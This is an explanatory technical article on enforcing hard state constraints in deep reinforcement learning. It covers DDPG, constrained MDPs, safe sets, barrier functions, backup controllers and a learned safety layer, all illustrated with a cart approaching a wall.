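# Hard state constraints in deep reinforcement learning: projection supervisors, safety layers and violations before training converges

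## State constraints, DDPG and the danger of an untrained policy

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. In deep reinforcement learning, the part it adjusts is a neural network. Engineers would like to use the method on machines that must operate within limits. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples the temperatures and pressures in a data-centre cooling plant, the angles and torques of a robot, and the distance between an autonomous vehicle and obstacles. A hard state constraint is a limit of this kind that must hold at every time step, including while the network is still learning.

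A simple task is enough to show the difficulty. A motor pushes a cart left or right along a straight rail to bring it to rest at a mark. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) includes this task, without a wall, among its simulated tests. This example adds a wall one metre to the right of the mark. The motor can change the cart's speed by at most 1 m/s each second, and the controller chooses a new push ten times a second. The *state* $s$ is the cart's position and velocity. The *action* $a$ is the push, a number between −1 (full left) and +1 (full right). After each step the controller receives a *reward* $r$, which is higher the closer the cart is to the mark. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, and an *episode* is one run, from a random starting position and velocity until time runs out or the cart hits the wall. The state constraint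 is that the cart's position, measured rightward from the mark, never exceeds one metre.

Checking the cart's position alone is not enough, because the cart has inertia. At 1 m/s it needs half a metre to stop, so a cart 30 cm from the wall at that speed is still within its limit but will hit the wall whatever the policy does. The *safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of allowed actions keeps the cart within its limit forever, so it excludes states like this one. The *safe actions* in a state are those that keep the next state in the safe set.

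### How DDPG learns

Lillicrap and colleagues introduced deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, for systems like the cart, whose actions are continuous. Older deep methods compared a finite list of actions and took the best. To use them, continuous forces must be divided into discrete settings, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of joints. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 2,187. DDPG instead trains two networks together. The *actor* $\mu(s)$ is the policy, and it outputs an action directly. The *critic* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the *return*, the sum of all later rewards if the controller takes action $a$ now and follows the actor afterwards. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ in the original experiments.

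At each time step the algorithm first acts:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \mathcal{N}_t$$

The term $\mathcal{N}_t$ is exploration noise, which lets the agent try actions other than the actor's output. The sum of the two is the *raw action*. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that tends to keep its sign for several steps, because noise drawn independently at each step largely cancels out in a system with momentum.

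The algorithm then stores the transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to a million of them, and draws a random minibatch of 64 to learn from. Consecutive moments of one run look much alike, and network training works badly on samples that resemble each other, so the random draw breaks up the sequence. For each transition $i$ in the minibatch the algorithm computes a target for the critic:

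$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q'\big(s_{i+1}, \mu'(s_{i+1})\big)$$

The target $y_i$ is the reward the system returned plus an estimate of all later rewards. DDPG then updates the critic's weights to reduce the average of $(y_i - Q(s_i,a_i))^2$.

The primes mark *target networks*, slowly updated copies of the actor and the critic. If we computed the targets with the critic itself, each update would also shift the targets, and the estimates could diverge. After every update, the copies therefore move only slightly towards the learned weights, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$, with $\tau = 0.001$.

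Last comes the actor. Its weights, here called $\phi$, move along the deterministic policy gradient, which the algorithm estimates as an average over the minibatch:

$$\nabla_\phi J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\phi\,\mu(s_i)\;\, \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(s_i)}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $N$ is the size of the minibatch. The first factor measures how the action changes with each of the actor's weights, and the second measures how the critic's estimate changes with the action. If the estimate rises as the push moves left, the update makes the actor push further left in that state. The reward does not appear directly in this formula, so the actor learns about the wall only through the critic.

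Two successors are now at least as common as DDPG. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which counters the critic's tendency to overestimate returns by training two critics and using the lower target, updating the actor less often, and adding a little noise to the action used in the target. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which replaces the deterministic actor with a random one and rewards it for high entropy (randomness) as well as for doing the task. Both remain in use, and *HypEMBER* (2026), for instance, trains with TD3, but neither set of changes addresses constraints.

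Lillicrap and colleagues gave the actor's last layer very small starting weights, so before any of this has had an effect, its outputs are close to zero. For a cart already rolling towards the wall, that means almost no braking. Fujimoto and colleagues ignored the actor for the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the task, and chose purely exploratory actions instead. At ten steps a second, the longer period lasts about 17 minutes. The danger also has no definite end. DDPG with neural networks is not guaranteed to converge, as Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice "converged" means that somebody judged the learning curve to have levelled off.

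### A limit at every step and a limit on the total

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement than the cart's. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $C$ to each transition and limits the expected total, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d$$

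and contrast with a limit on every single transition:

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for all } t$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and lists the constraint on expected total cost among the most popular. This constraint is popular largely because it is convenient to use. The total cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so the same methods can estimate it and subtract a weighted version of it from the reward.

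A limit on the expected total cost permits individual violations because it applies to an average. If hitting the wall gives the cart a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the budget $d$ is 0.1, then a policy that hits the wall in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint exactly, leaving the discount aside. The average also runs over starting states, so a policy can be unsafe from some of them as long as the others make up for it, which is the main objection raised in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). Where the cost is a graded quantity such as temperature, several cool hours can offset a hot one. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prevent this by adding up only the excess above the threshold at each step. Discounting also reduces the weight of late violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 adds less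 than 1% of its cost to the sum.

*FISAR* (2020) shows that a per-step limit is equivalent to a limit on total cost if each violation has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, the episode is finite, nothing is discounted and the budget is zero. Since no cost is negative, the costs can average zero only if they are all zero. The formalism can therefore express a hard limit, and the permission to violate it comes from the positive budget and the discount. In practice, people choose positive budgets.

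A per-step limit can apply to every intermediate policy during training or only to the final one, and Zhao and colleagues classify methods by this difference. Zuo and colleagues' method has a per-step constraint but belongs in the final-policy group, because it allows violations during exploration and bounds their accumulated size. Such violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that real systems usually have no separate training environment, so the exploratory actions happen on the actual plant.

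### Why a penalty comes too late

The obvious remedy, subtracting a large penalty $p$ from the reward whenever the cart hits the wall, has no effect on training before the first collision. The penalty enters the critic's target $y_i$ only for transitions that contain a collision. Until the buffer holds one, $p$ appears in no target and no gradient. Two training runs with the same random seed are therefore identical until the first collision, even if one uses a penalty of 10 and the other a penalty of a million.

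One collision is not enough to teach the agent to brake in time either. If the buffer holds 10,000 transitions and one of them is a collision, a minibatch of 64 contains it about once in 156 updates. At first the penalty lowers the critic's estimate mainly for the last state before impact, where braking no longer helps. A cart coasting at 1 m/s must start to brake at least five steps earlier, and the estimates for those earlier states depend on the target networks, which at $\tau = 0.001$ take roughly 690 updates to cover half the distance to the learned weights. A network generalises between neighbouring states, so the low values need not spread back one step at a time. The delay in a real run may well be shorter, but the cart keeps moving during it. Dalal and colleagues point out that an agent that learns from penalties has to violate the constraints often enough for the bad outcomes to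 spread through its value estimates.

The designer can make the penalty gradual, so that the reward falls as the cart approaches the wall and the critic gets a learning signal before any collision. This probably reduces the number of collisions. But in the first episode the policy's weights have not yet had a useful update, and a term in the reward does not stop an action. The designer can also fill the buffer beforehand with old records that include violations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect violations to be very rare in the logs of real systems because the operators avoided them.

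Penalties can still be useful. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of deterministic systems, any penalty above some finite threshold makes the *optimal* controller both safe and optimal for the original constrained task. This result concerns the end point of learning, and the paper states that learning safely is not its focus. The result is also weaker for SAC, whose objective rewards randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that, with such an objective, a large penalty yields a policy that is safe only up to a chosen tolerance. In practice, training only approximates the optimum, and *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that such an approximation carries no guarantee, especially in states unlike those in the training data.

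*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that a finite number of trials can be enough to learn safe actions in an unknown environment, even when the limits must hold with probability one. The learner must trade off how quickly it detects unsafe actions against how much exposure to unsafe events it accepts. If it starts with no knowledge of the system, it can keep that exposure small but cannot rule it out. Keeping the cart off the wall from the first step therefore requires prior knowledge, such as a model of the cart or data on how it responds to a push, and a mechanism that changes the action before it reaches the motor.

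### Three events that go by the name of failure

Once such a correction stands between the policy and the motor, "the policy failed before it converged" can describe three different events.

*The raw action is unsafe.* The cart is 60 cm from the wall, moving towards it at 1 m/s, and the actor outputs a full push to the right. One step later the cart would need about 60 cm to stop and would have less than 50 cm left. The correction replaces this action with the nearest safe one, which here is no push, and the cart stays in the safe set. The system is working as intended. With an unconverged policy this can happen many times a minute. The *intervention rate*, the share of steps on which it happens, measures how often the policy and its noise produce unsafe actions.

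A constraint is broken when the *executed action*, the one the motor receives after any correction, takes the system outside its limits, for example by carrying the cart past the one-metre line. Later improvement in the policy cannot undo the violation. Dalal and colleagues aim for zero violations of this kind throughout learning. If one occurs while a correction is running, the cause must include a fault in the correction or its assumptions, because a working correction would have replaced the policy's bad action. For example, the correction may assume a braking force that the real motor cannot deliver.

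*The policy is unsafe when run without its correction.* This flaw in the trained network is hidden while the correction is on. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a vertical loop under a three-metre ceiling, with a projection that moved every raw action to the closest safe one. With the projection in place, all test episodes were safe. When they removed it after training, safety fell to 0%. The reference loop rises above the ceiling, so the network had probably learned to aim too high and rely on the projection to keep the quadrotor below it. Their safety guarantee covers any policy behind the projection, in their words "independently of convergence".

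Some designers count a method as successful only if the network becomes safe on its own. The method in *Learn With Imagination* (2023), for example, uses a safety filter in the training environment but not at evaluation. Yun and colleagues keep the projection on permanently, so the 0% is not a failure by their standard.

The three events can occur in almost any combination. A new policy with a sound correction constantly outputs unsafe actions but breaks no limit, though it would crash the cart at once without the correction. A policy that is safe without its correction can still produce unsafe raw actions during training, because exploration noise is added to its output. And a correction based on an overestimate of the cart's braking power can leave every raw action unchanged, giving an intervention rate of zero, while the cart runs into the wall.

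## From limits on the state to a set of safe actions

A correction could predict the next state for every possible push and reject the pushes that carry the cart past the wall. This one-step check is not enough. Suppose the cart is 0.9 m to the right of the mark and moving right at 0.5 m/s. If $p$ is its position, $v$ its velocity and $a$ the push, which the motor holds for 0.1 seconds, the next state is

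$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a$$

Even a full push to the right moves the cart only to 0.955 m, so every action passes the check. But if the controller brakes fully from this moment on, the cart still hits the wall:

| Steps of full braking | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.005 | 0.2 |

After one step of braking, every action would still pass. After two steps none does, and by then no push can help.

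### The safe set and the safe actions

Under full braking, a cart moving right at speed $v$ takes $v$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, and travels $v^2/2$ metres. It can stay within its limit exactly when

$$p + \frac{v^2}{2} \le 1 \quad \text{if } v > 0, \qquad p \le 1 \quad \text{if } v \le 0$$

These states are the cart's safe set. The state in the table is outside it, because 0.9 + 0.125 = 1.025, and the cart would stop 2.5 cm beyond the wall. (If the limit had to hold only at the instants when the controller acts, the condition would be too strict by about a millimetre at most.)

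While the cart moves right, the safe actions are therefore those with $p' + v'^2/2 \le 1$. At 0.8 m and 0.5 m/s, this condition allows every push from −1 up to about 0.44. If the policy proposes 0.9, which the one-step check would have allowed, the nearest safe action is about 0.44.

Disturbances make the safe set smaller. If the rail can tilt enough for gravity to add as much as 0.2 m/s² of acceleration towards the wall, the designer can count on only 0.8 m/s² of deceleration. The stopping distance at 1 m/s then grows from 50 cm to 62.5 cm.

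For a general system, write $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where the disturbance $w_t$ can take any value in a known set $\mathcal{W}$. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the constraint set, which contains all states that satisfy the limits now, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of allowed actions. A set $\mathcal{S}$ inside $\mathcal{X}$ is *robust control invariant* if

$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there is an } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ such that } f(s,a,w) \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

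Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, give this definition for discrete-time systems, and drop the word "robust" when there is no disturbance. The safe set is the largest set with this property. Designers often have to settle for a smaller one, which still protects the system but forbids some harmless behaviour. For whichever set $\mathcal{S}$ the designer has, the safe action set is

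$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{S}}(s) = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} : f(s,a,w) \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W} \,\}$$

### The proof and its assumptions

Suppose the system starts in $\mathcal{S}$ and the correction applies only safe actions. If the state $s_t$ is in $\mathcal{S}$, then $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{S}}(s_t)$ contains at least one action, because $\mathcal{S}$ is control invariant. The correction applies an action from this set, which by definition keeps the next state in $\mathcal{S}$ whatever the disturbance. By induction, every later state is in $\mathcal{S}$. Since $\mathcal{S}$ lies inside the constraint set, the system never breaks a limit. *Recursive feasibility* is the property that taking a safe action now guarantees that a safe action exists at the next step.

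This argument holds however good or bad the policy is. The raw action influences which safe action the correction chooses, but the induction step works for any safe action. The policy can be untrained, change from one step to the next, or even steer toward the wall. In *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) place no conditions on the policy behind their correction and explicitly allow a neural network that is still learning.

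The proof does rest on five other assumptions, and if any one of them is false the system can leave $\mathcal{S}$:

- The system starts in $\mathcal{S}$. A cart that starts at 0.9 m and 0.5 m/s will hit the wall whatever the correction does.
- The model $f$ is correct, the measured state is the true one, and every disturbance lies in $\mathcal{W}$.
- The safe action set is never empty. This follows if $\mathcal{S}$ really is control invariant, but not if it is only an approximation to such a set.
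- The computer finds an action that lies exactly in the safe action set, and finds it in time.
- The motor applies that action as computed, for the whole step.

*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) illustrates how much a safety filter depends on the disturbance bound, using tests on models of a two-wheeled balancing robot. With a linear model, the filter always had a safe action available at all 16 extreme combinations of the uncertain parameters. With a nonlinear model and a tighter motor limit, it ran out of safe actions because the robot's behaviour was outside the range that the certificate covered.

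### Working backwards from the limits

The definition of control invariance leads directly to a method for computing the largest such set. Start with the whole constraint set, $K_0 = \mathcal{X}$, and repeat:

$$K_{i+1} = \{\, s \in K_i : \text{some } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ gives } f(s,a,w) \in K_i \text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W} \,\}$$

Each round removes the states from which no action is sure to lead back into the current set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is control invariant. The third round removes the cart's state at 0.9 m and 0.5 m/s, just as full braking from that state fails at the third step. For carts no faster than 1 m/s, rounds after the tenth remove nothing.

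Stopping the iteration too early is dangerous because, as Li and colleagues prove, a state in the $k$-th set can stay within the limits for at least $k$ steps but may violate them at step $k+1$. In some systems the sets never stop shrinking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) use a "sufficiently large" $k$ in practice, so the guarantee is approximate unless the sets have stopped changing.

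That earlier paper applies the method to a car following another car, a task much like the cart's. The state is the gap, the relative speed and the following car's own speed. The following car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the designers treat the leading car's acceleration, up to 1.5 m/s² either way, as the disturbance. Because the model is linear, they can store each set as a union of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. This representation also works when the unsafe region consists of several separate obstacles, but the number of polyhedra can grow with each round. Finding the nearest safe action then requires a mixed-integer quadratic program, because the computer must also choose which side of each obstacle to pass on.

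For nonlinear systems, the usual approach is to divide the state space into a grid. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the continuous-time version of the method, computes for each starting state the largest safety margin that any control can maintain:

$$V(s) = \sup_{a(\cdot)} \; \inf_{t \ge 0} \; m(s(t))$$

Here $m$ is the distance to the nearest limit, negative once the state is outside, and the safe set is the set of states where $V(s) \ge 0$. For a pendulum with two state variables, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, computed $V$ on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop, then shrank the set slightly to allow for numerical error. The grid quickly becomes too large as the number of variables grows. With 100 points per variable, a quadrotor with ten state variables would need $10^{20}$ points.

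In *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) made this computation much faster for systems with a particular structure. The cart has this structure. If one cart starts at least as far right as another and moves right at least as fast, and both receive the same push, this will still be true at the next step. So if a state is safe, every state further from the wall at the same speed is also safe, and the algorithm only needs to store the rightmost safe position for each speed. In each round, a binary search updates that position for each speed, and a graphics processor can run all the searches at once.

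On problems with three state variables, their program handled grids of $10^{14}$ cells in at most 70 seconds. For one cruise-control problem with $10^9$ cells, it took 17 milliseconds, compared with about two minutes for an improved version of the earlier algorithm. The method requires the monotone structure, and its memory grows as $N^{d-1}$ for $d$ variables with $N$ points each, so it lowers the exponent by only one. In a simulated left turn across traffic, Sonmez and colleagues recomputed the sets in under a tenth of a second whenever an oncoming car changed speed. But their controller penalised states outside the set rather than forbidding them, so this demonstration has no formal guarantee.

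### Sets built around a fixed controller

Much of the computation comes from considering every possible action at every state. A designer can avoid this by choosing one controller in advance and finding the states from which it keeps the system within the limits forever. The resulting set is usually smaller than the safe set.

For linear systems this gives the *maximal output-admissible set*. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, start from the model $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + Ew_t$ and a linear controller $a = Ks + Lg$, which steers the system towards a constant target $g$. The limits apply to outputs $y = Cs + Da$, which must stay in a region $\mathcal{Y}$ with flat sides. With $\tilde A = A + BK$ and $\tilde C = C + DK$, the set is

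$$\mathcal{O}_\infty = \{\, (s,g) : \tilde C \tilde A^t s + \tilde F_t\, g \in \mathcal{Y}_t \text{ for } t = 0, 1, 2, \dots \}$$

The expression before the membership sign is the output $t$ steps ahead if there is no disturbance, and $\tilde F_t$ collects the effect of the target. The region $\mathcal{Y}_t$ is $\mathcal{Y}$ shrunk by the largest error that disturbances can build up in $t$ steps:

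$$\mathcal{Y}_t = \mathcal{Y} \ominus \tilde C\,\big(E\mathcal{W} \oplus \tilde A E\mathcal{W} \oplus \dots \oplus \tilde A^{t-1}E\mathcal{W}\big)$$

The sign $\oplus$ adds sets together, and $\ominus$ shrinks one set by another. The controller is stable, so the effect of the starting state dies away. If the designer also requires the final resting output to lie slightly inside the limits, a finite number of the infinitely many conditions implies all the others.

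The designer must know the matrices, a bound on the disturbance and a stabilising controller. The linear inequalities are computed once, in advance. At each step, the correction selects the action closest to the raw action, among those whose next state is admissible for at least one target. With the usual squared distance, this is a small quadratic program. Fang and colleagues describe the method as efficient and scalable, but it only handles convex limits. It is also conservative, because a linear controller brakes less hard as the cart slows down and so needs more room to stop than $v^2/2$.

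An ellipsoid $\{s : s^\top P s \le \rho\}$ is simpler to store, since $P$ has only 55 separate entries for ten state variables. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Linear Systems with State and Input Constraints* (Chakrabarty, Quirynen and colleagues, 2019) finds one with a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices. One condition, $(A+BK)^\top P\,(A+BK) \preceq \lambda P$ with $\lambda < 1$, makes $s^\top P s$ shrink at every step under the controller, and another keeps the ellipsoid within the limits. The method can improve the controller from data without requiring $A$, but it needs $B$, a stabilising controller and a safe ellipsoid to start with.

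### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes the set by a formula. The designer looks for a function $h$ that is at least zero on the set and negative outside it. In discrete time, one sufficient condition is that from every state in the set some allowed action achieves

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

If the correction enforces this at each step, then $h(s_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t h(s_0) \ge 0$, and the state stays in the set. With $\eta = 1$ the inequality only requires the next state to be in the set. A smaller $\eta$ also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary.

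While the cart moves right, the function $h = 1 - p - v^2/2$ works because full braking keeps it constant until the cart is about to stop. When the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.5 m/s, $\eta = 1$ allows pushes up to 0.44. With $\eta = 0.5$, the correction requires a braking push of at least 0.23.

The distance to the wall, $h = 1 - p$, does not work. With $\eta = 0.5$, some actions are still allowed at 0.9 m and 0.5 m/s, but none are allowed after one step of full braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a geometric limit alone does not guarantee that a suitable action exists.

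In continuous time, under mild conditions, the designer only has to check that the system can turn back at the boundary of the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues point out that this result, Nagumo's theorem, has no general counterpart in discrete time. A system that moves in steps can jump out of the set from its interior. For example, a full push at 0.8 m and 0.5 m/s takes the cart from well inside the safe set to well outside it in one step. The designer must therefore check the barrier condition throughout the set.

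Once $h$ is known, the correction needs only a model and one inequality per step. In continuous time, if the action enters the dynamics linearly, the inequality is linear in the action, and a quadratic program finds the nearest safe action. In discrete time the inequality can still be nonlinear in the action, as it is for the cart, where $h(s_{t+1})$ contains $a^2$.

Finding $h$ is the hard part. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes barrier functions as easier to obtain than the largest invariant set, but they generally cover only part of that set and are still difficult to construct for nonlinear systems. Sum-of-squares programming, a standard technique, searches for $h$ among polynomials, but Yun and colleagues note that it scales poorly with the number of states and the degree of the polynomial. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction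 from Design-Time Identification* (2026), constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators is still an open problem.

### Backup controllers

The set does not have to exist as a formula or a table at all. The designer can choose a *backup controller* $\pi_b$ and a small *base set* $\mathcal{B}$ in which the backup can keep the system safe forever. A simulation then decides whether a given state belongs to the larger set

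$$\mathcal{C}_N = \{\, s : \pi_b \text{ keeps the system in } \mathcal{X} \text{ for } N \text{ steps and brings it into } \mathcal{B} \text{ by step } N \,\}$$

This set is control invariant because, if the system is in $\mathcal{C}_N$ and follows the backup for one step, the rest of the simulated path still leads to $\mathcal{B}$, and the backup can keep the system there for the extra step at the end. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* explains how to use this property to guarantee that a barrier-based correction has a solution.

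For the cart, the base set can be all positions up to the wall at zero speed, with full braking as the backup. From 0.8 m and 0.5 m/s, the backup stops the cart at 0.925 m after five steps, so the state is in $\mathcal{C}_5$. A backup that brakes at half strength needs $v^2$ metres to stop, so the cart would end up at 1.05 m and the same state would be rejected. A short horizon also shrinks the set. With $N = 5$, full braking cannot certify any speed above 0.5 m/s.

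Kim and colleagues compare three ways to use such a backup. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy's action followed by the backup. If this path is safe, it applies the action; otherwise it applies the backup. A backup barrier function selects the safe action closest to the policy's action. Gatekeeper simulates the policy for longer before switching to the backup, and keeps the longest stretch for which the whole path is safe.

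In a simulated corridor with a moving obstacle, the robot followed its original controller on 55% of steps with shielding, 29% with the backup barrier and 88% with gatekeeper. It reached the goal only with gatekeeper. Gatekeeper's advantage may be smaller for a policy that is still learning, because its longer simulation requires predicting the policy's future actions, which exploration noise and changing weights make difficult.

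Yun and colleagues, who kept the projection permanently active on a quadrotor flying under a ceiling, trained the backup controller by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for reaching the base set quickly without breaking a limit. Only the base set, a small region around an equilibrium, needs a mathematical certificate. If the learned backup fails from some state in simulation, that state is excluded from the safe set.

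The learned backup could rescue the quadrotor from 69% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for a hand-designed backup. For a simpler vehicle with three state variables, a longer horizon let the set cover 98% of the set found by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on the cross-section examined.

Simulating the backup and its sensitivity to the starting state takes computation proportional to the horizon and to the cube of the number of state variables, which avoids the exponential growth of a grid. A decision for the ten-state quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.82 with two extra walls. Backup controllers are therefore probably the most practical of the four approaches for systems with many state variables, provided a good model exists. The guarantee of Yun and colleagues assumes a known model without random disturbances, and they leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests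 to future work.

### Letting the system leave the set for a while

The system can stay inside any of these sets at every step. The generalized action governor of Fang and colleagues, a module that corrects the actions of any policy, uses a set that the system may leave temporarily. From any state in this set, a nominal controller with a suitable fixed target must respect the limits forever and eventually bring the system back into the set. Fang and colleagues call this eventual return *returnability*.

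For the cart, a box containing all states within 0.8 m of the mark and no faster than 0.5 m/s is enough. The nominal controller brakes fully and then rolls the cart slowly back to the mark. The box is not control invariant, because a cart at its right edge moving right at 0.5 m/s leaves it whatever the motor does. But under the nominal controller, that cart stops 0.925 m from the mark, before reaching the wall, and then rolls back.

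At each step, the governor looks for the action closest to the raw one that satisfies the current limits and leads into the set under every possible disturbance. If no such action exists, it applies the nominal controller. When the state is still in the set, the governor can choose the target that brings the nominal action closest to the raw one; otherwise, it keeps the previous target.

This is safe as long as the governor found an action leading into the set at the start. The last such action it found brought the system into the set, and from there the nominal controller can respect the limits for as long as necessary. The system can therefore stay within the limits even at steps where no such action exists.

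Returnable sets can be easier to find and much simpler to store. The box needs only two numbers, while the true safe set has a curved boundary. With a returnable set, however, the learner sometimes loses control for several steps in a row, until some action can take the system back into the set.

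## A safety layer learned from logged data

Computing a safe set requires a model of the system. Many plants have no model that is good enough, but they usually have logs. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues designed a correction, called a *safety layer*, that learns from such logs. It follows the last layer of the policy network and changes each raw action just enough to keep certain measured quantities, such as a temperature or the closeness to a wall, under their limits. Each of these quantities is called a *safety signal*.

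Earlier methods for learning safely from old data required knowing which policy had produced the data, because they estimated the consequences of an action many steps ahead. In a real plant, the actions were chosen by operators and complicated software, whose behaviour nobody can write as a formula. The safety layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can learn from single transitions from any source. But it does not compute a safe set and, like any one-step check, it works only if the system can escape danger within one or a few steps. Dalal and colleagues intend it for physical systems where they consider this plausible.

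### Fitting the model

Each record in the log consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. For each safety signal $c$, the model is

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $g$ is a small neural network that takes the state and returns one number for each component of the action. The number estimates how much the signal rises when that component rises by one. It can vary with the state in any way the network can represent, but in a given state the predicted signal is linear in the action. Training chooses the network's weights to minimise

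$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \big(c(s') - c(s) - g(s)^\top a\big)^2$$

Dalal and colleagues generated their data in a simulator, running 1,000 episodes for each task. In each episode, an agent started at a random position and took a random action at every step until time ran out or it broke a limit. A network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough, and training it further during reinforcement learning did not help.

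An earlier version of the safety layer used a network that takes the state and the action together as input. Such a network can represent a nonlinear response to the action, but then no formula gives the nearest safe action. The layer has to search for it by gradient descent at every time step, which can end in a local optimum, and the designer has to tune a weight for each constraint. This version corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow and numerically unstable.

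Accuracy on the data was a poor guide to safety. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by drawing one random action per episode and holding it throughout, the model's predictions improved, but the safety layer built on it performed worse. They concluded that the data must be exploratory.

The cart on its rail shows how this can happen. Its position changes by $0.1v + 0.005a$ in one step, and the model has no term for motion that occurs without a push. Suppose the motor has pushed fully to the right for one second. The cart now moves at 1 m/s and covers 10.5 cm in the next step, which the model can match only with $g = 0.105$. The model then predicts that a full push to the left would move the cart 10.5 cm to the left, when it would actually still move 9.5 cm to the right. If the push is random at every step, it is independent of the current speed, and the best fit is $g = 0.005$, the true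 effect of the push. The predicted positions are now wrong by 10 cm at this speed, but the predicted effect of changing the push is correct.

### The nearest safe action in closed form

Write $\hat a$ for the raw action, $c_i$ for the signals and $C_i$ for their limits. The layer has to solve

$$\min_a \tfrac12 \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

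This is a quadratic program, and because it is convex, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify its solution. They attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each constraint. At the solution $a^*$, which must satisfy all the constraints, two equations hold:

$$a^* = \hat a - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(s), \qquad \lambda_i\,\big(c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a^* - C_i\big) = 0$$

The first equation implies that the correction moves the action only against the directions in which the signals rise. The second sets the multiplier to zero for every constraint that is not at its limit.

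Dalal and colleagues now assume that at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that it has a positive multiplier. If none is active, the raw action passes unchanged. If constraint $i$ is active, the predicted signal lies exactly at its limit. Inserting $a^* = \hat a - \lambda_i g_i$ into $c_i + g_i^\top a^* = C_i$ gives

$$c_i + g_i^\top \hat a - \lambda_i\, g_i^\top g_i = C_i$$

and therefore

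$$\lambda_i = \left[\frac{c_i + g_i^\top \hat a - C_i}{g_i^\top g_i}\right]^+, \qquad a^* = \hat a - \lambda_i\, g_i$$

The numerator is the model's prediction of how far the raw action would take the signal over its limit. The operator $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero, so the correction is zero when none is needed.

Suppose a signal stands at 0.8 with a limit of 0.9, the network returns $g = (0.3,\ 0.1)$, and the raw action is $(1,\ 0)$. The model predicts a signal of $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$, which is 0.2 too high. Since $g^\top g = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1$, the multiplier is $0.2/0.1 = 2$. The executed action is

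$$(1,\ 0) - 2 \times (0.3,\ 0.1) = (0.4,\ -0.2)$$

and the predicted signal is $0.8 + 0.12 - 0.02 = 0.9$, exactly the limit. The layer also changes the second component, although the policy had left it at zero, because this component affects the signal too. Reducing only the first component would have required a slightly larger change, 0.67 instead of 0.63.

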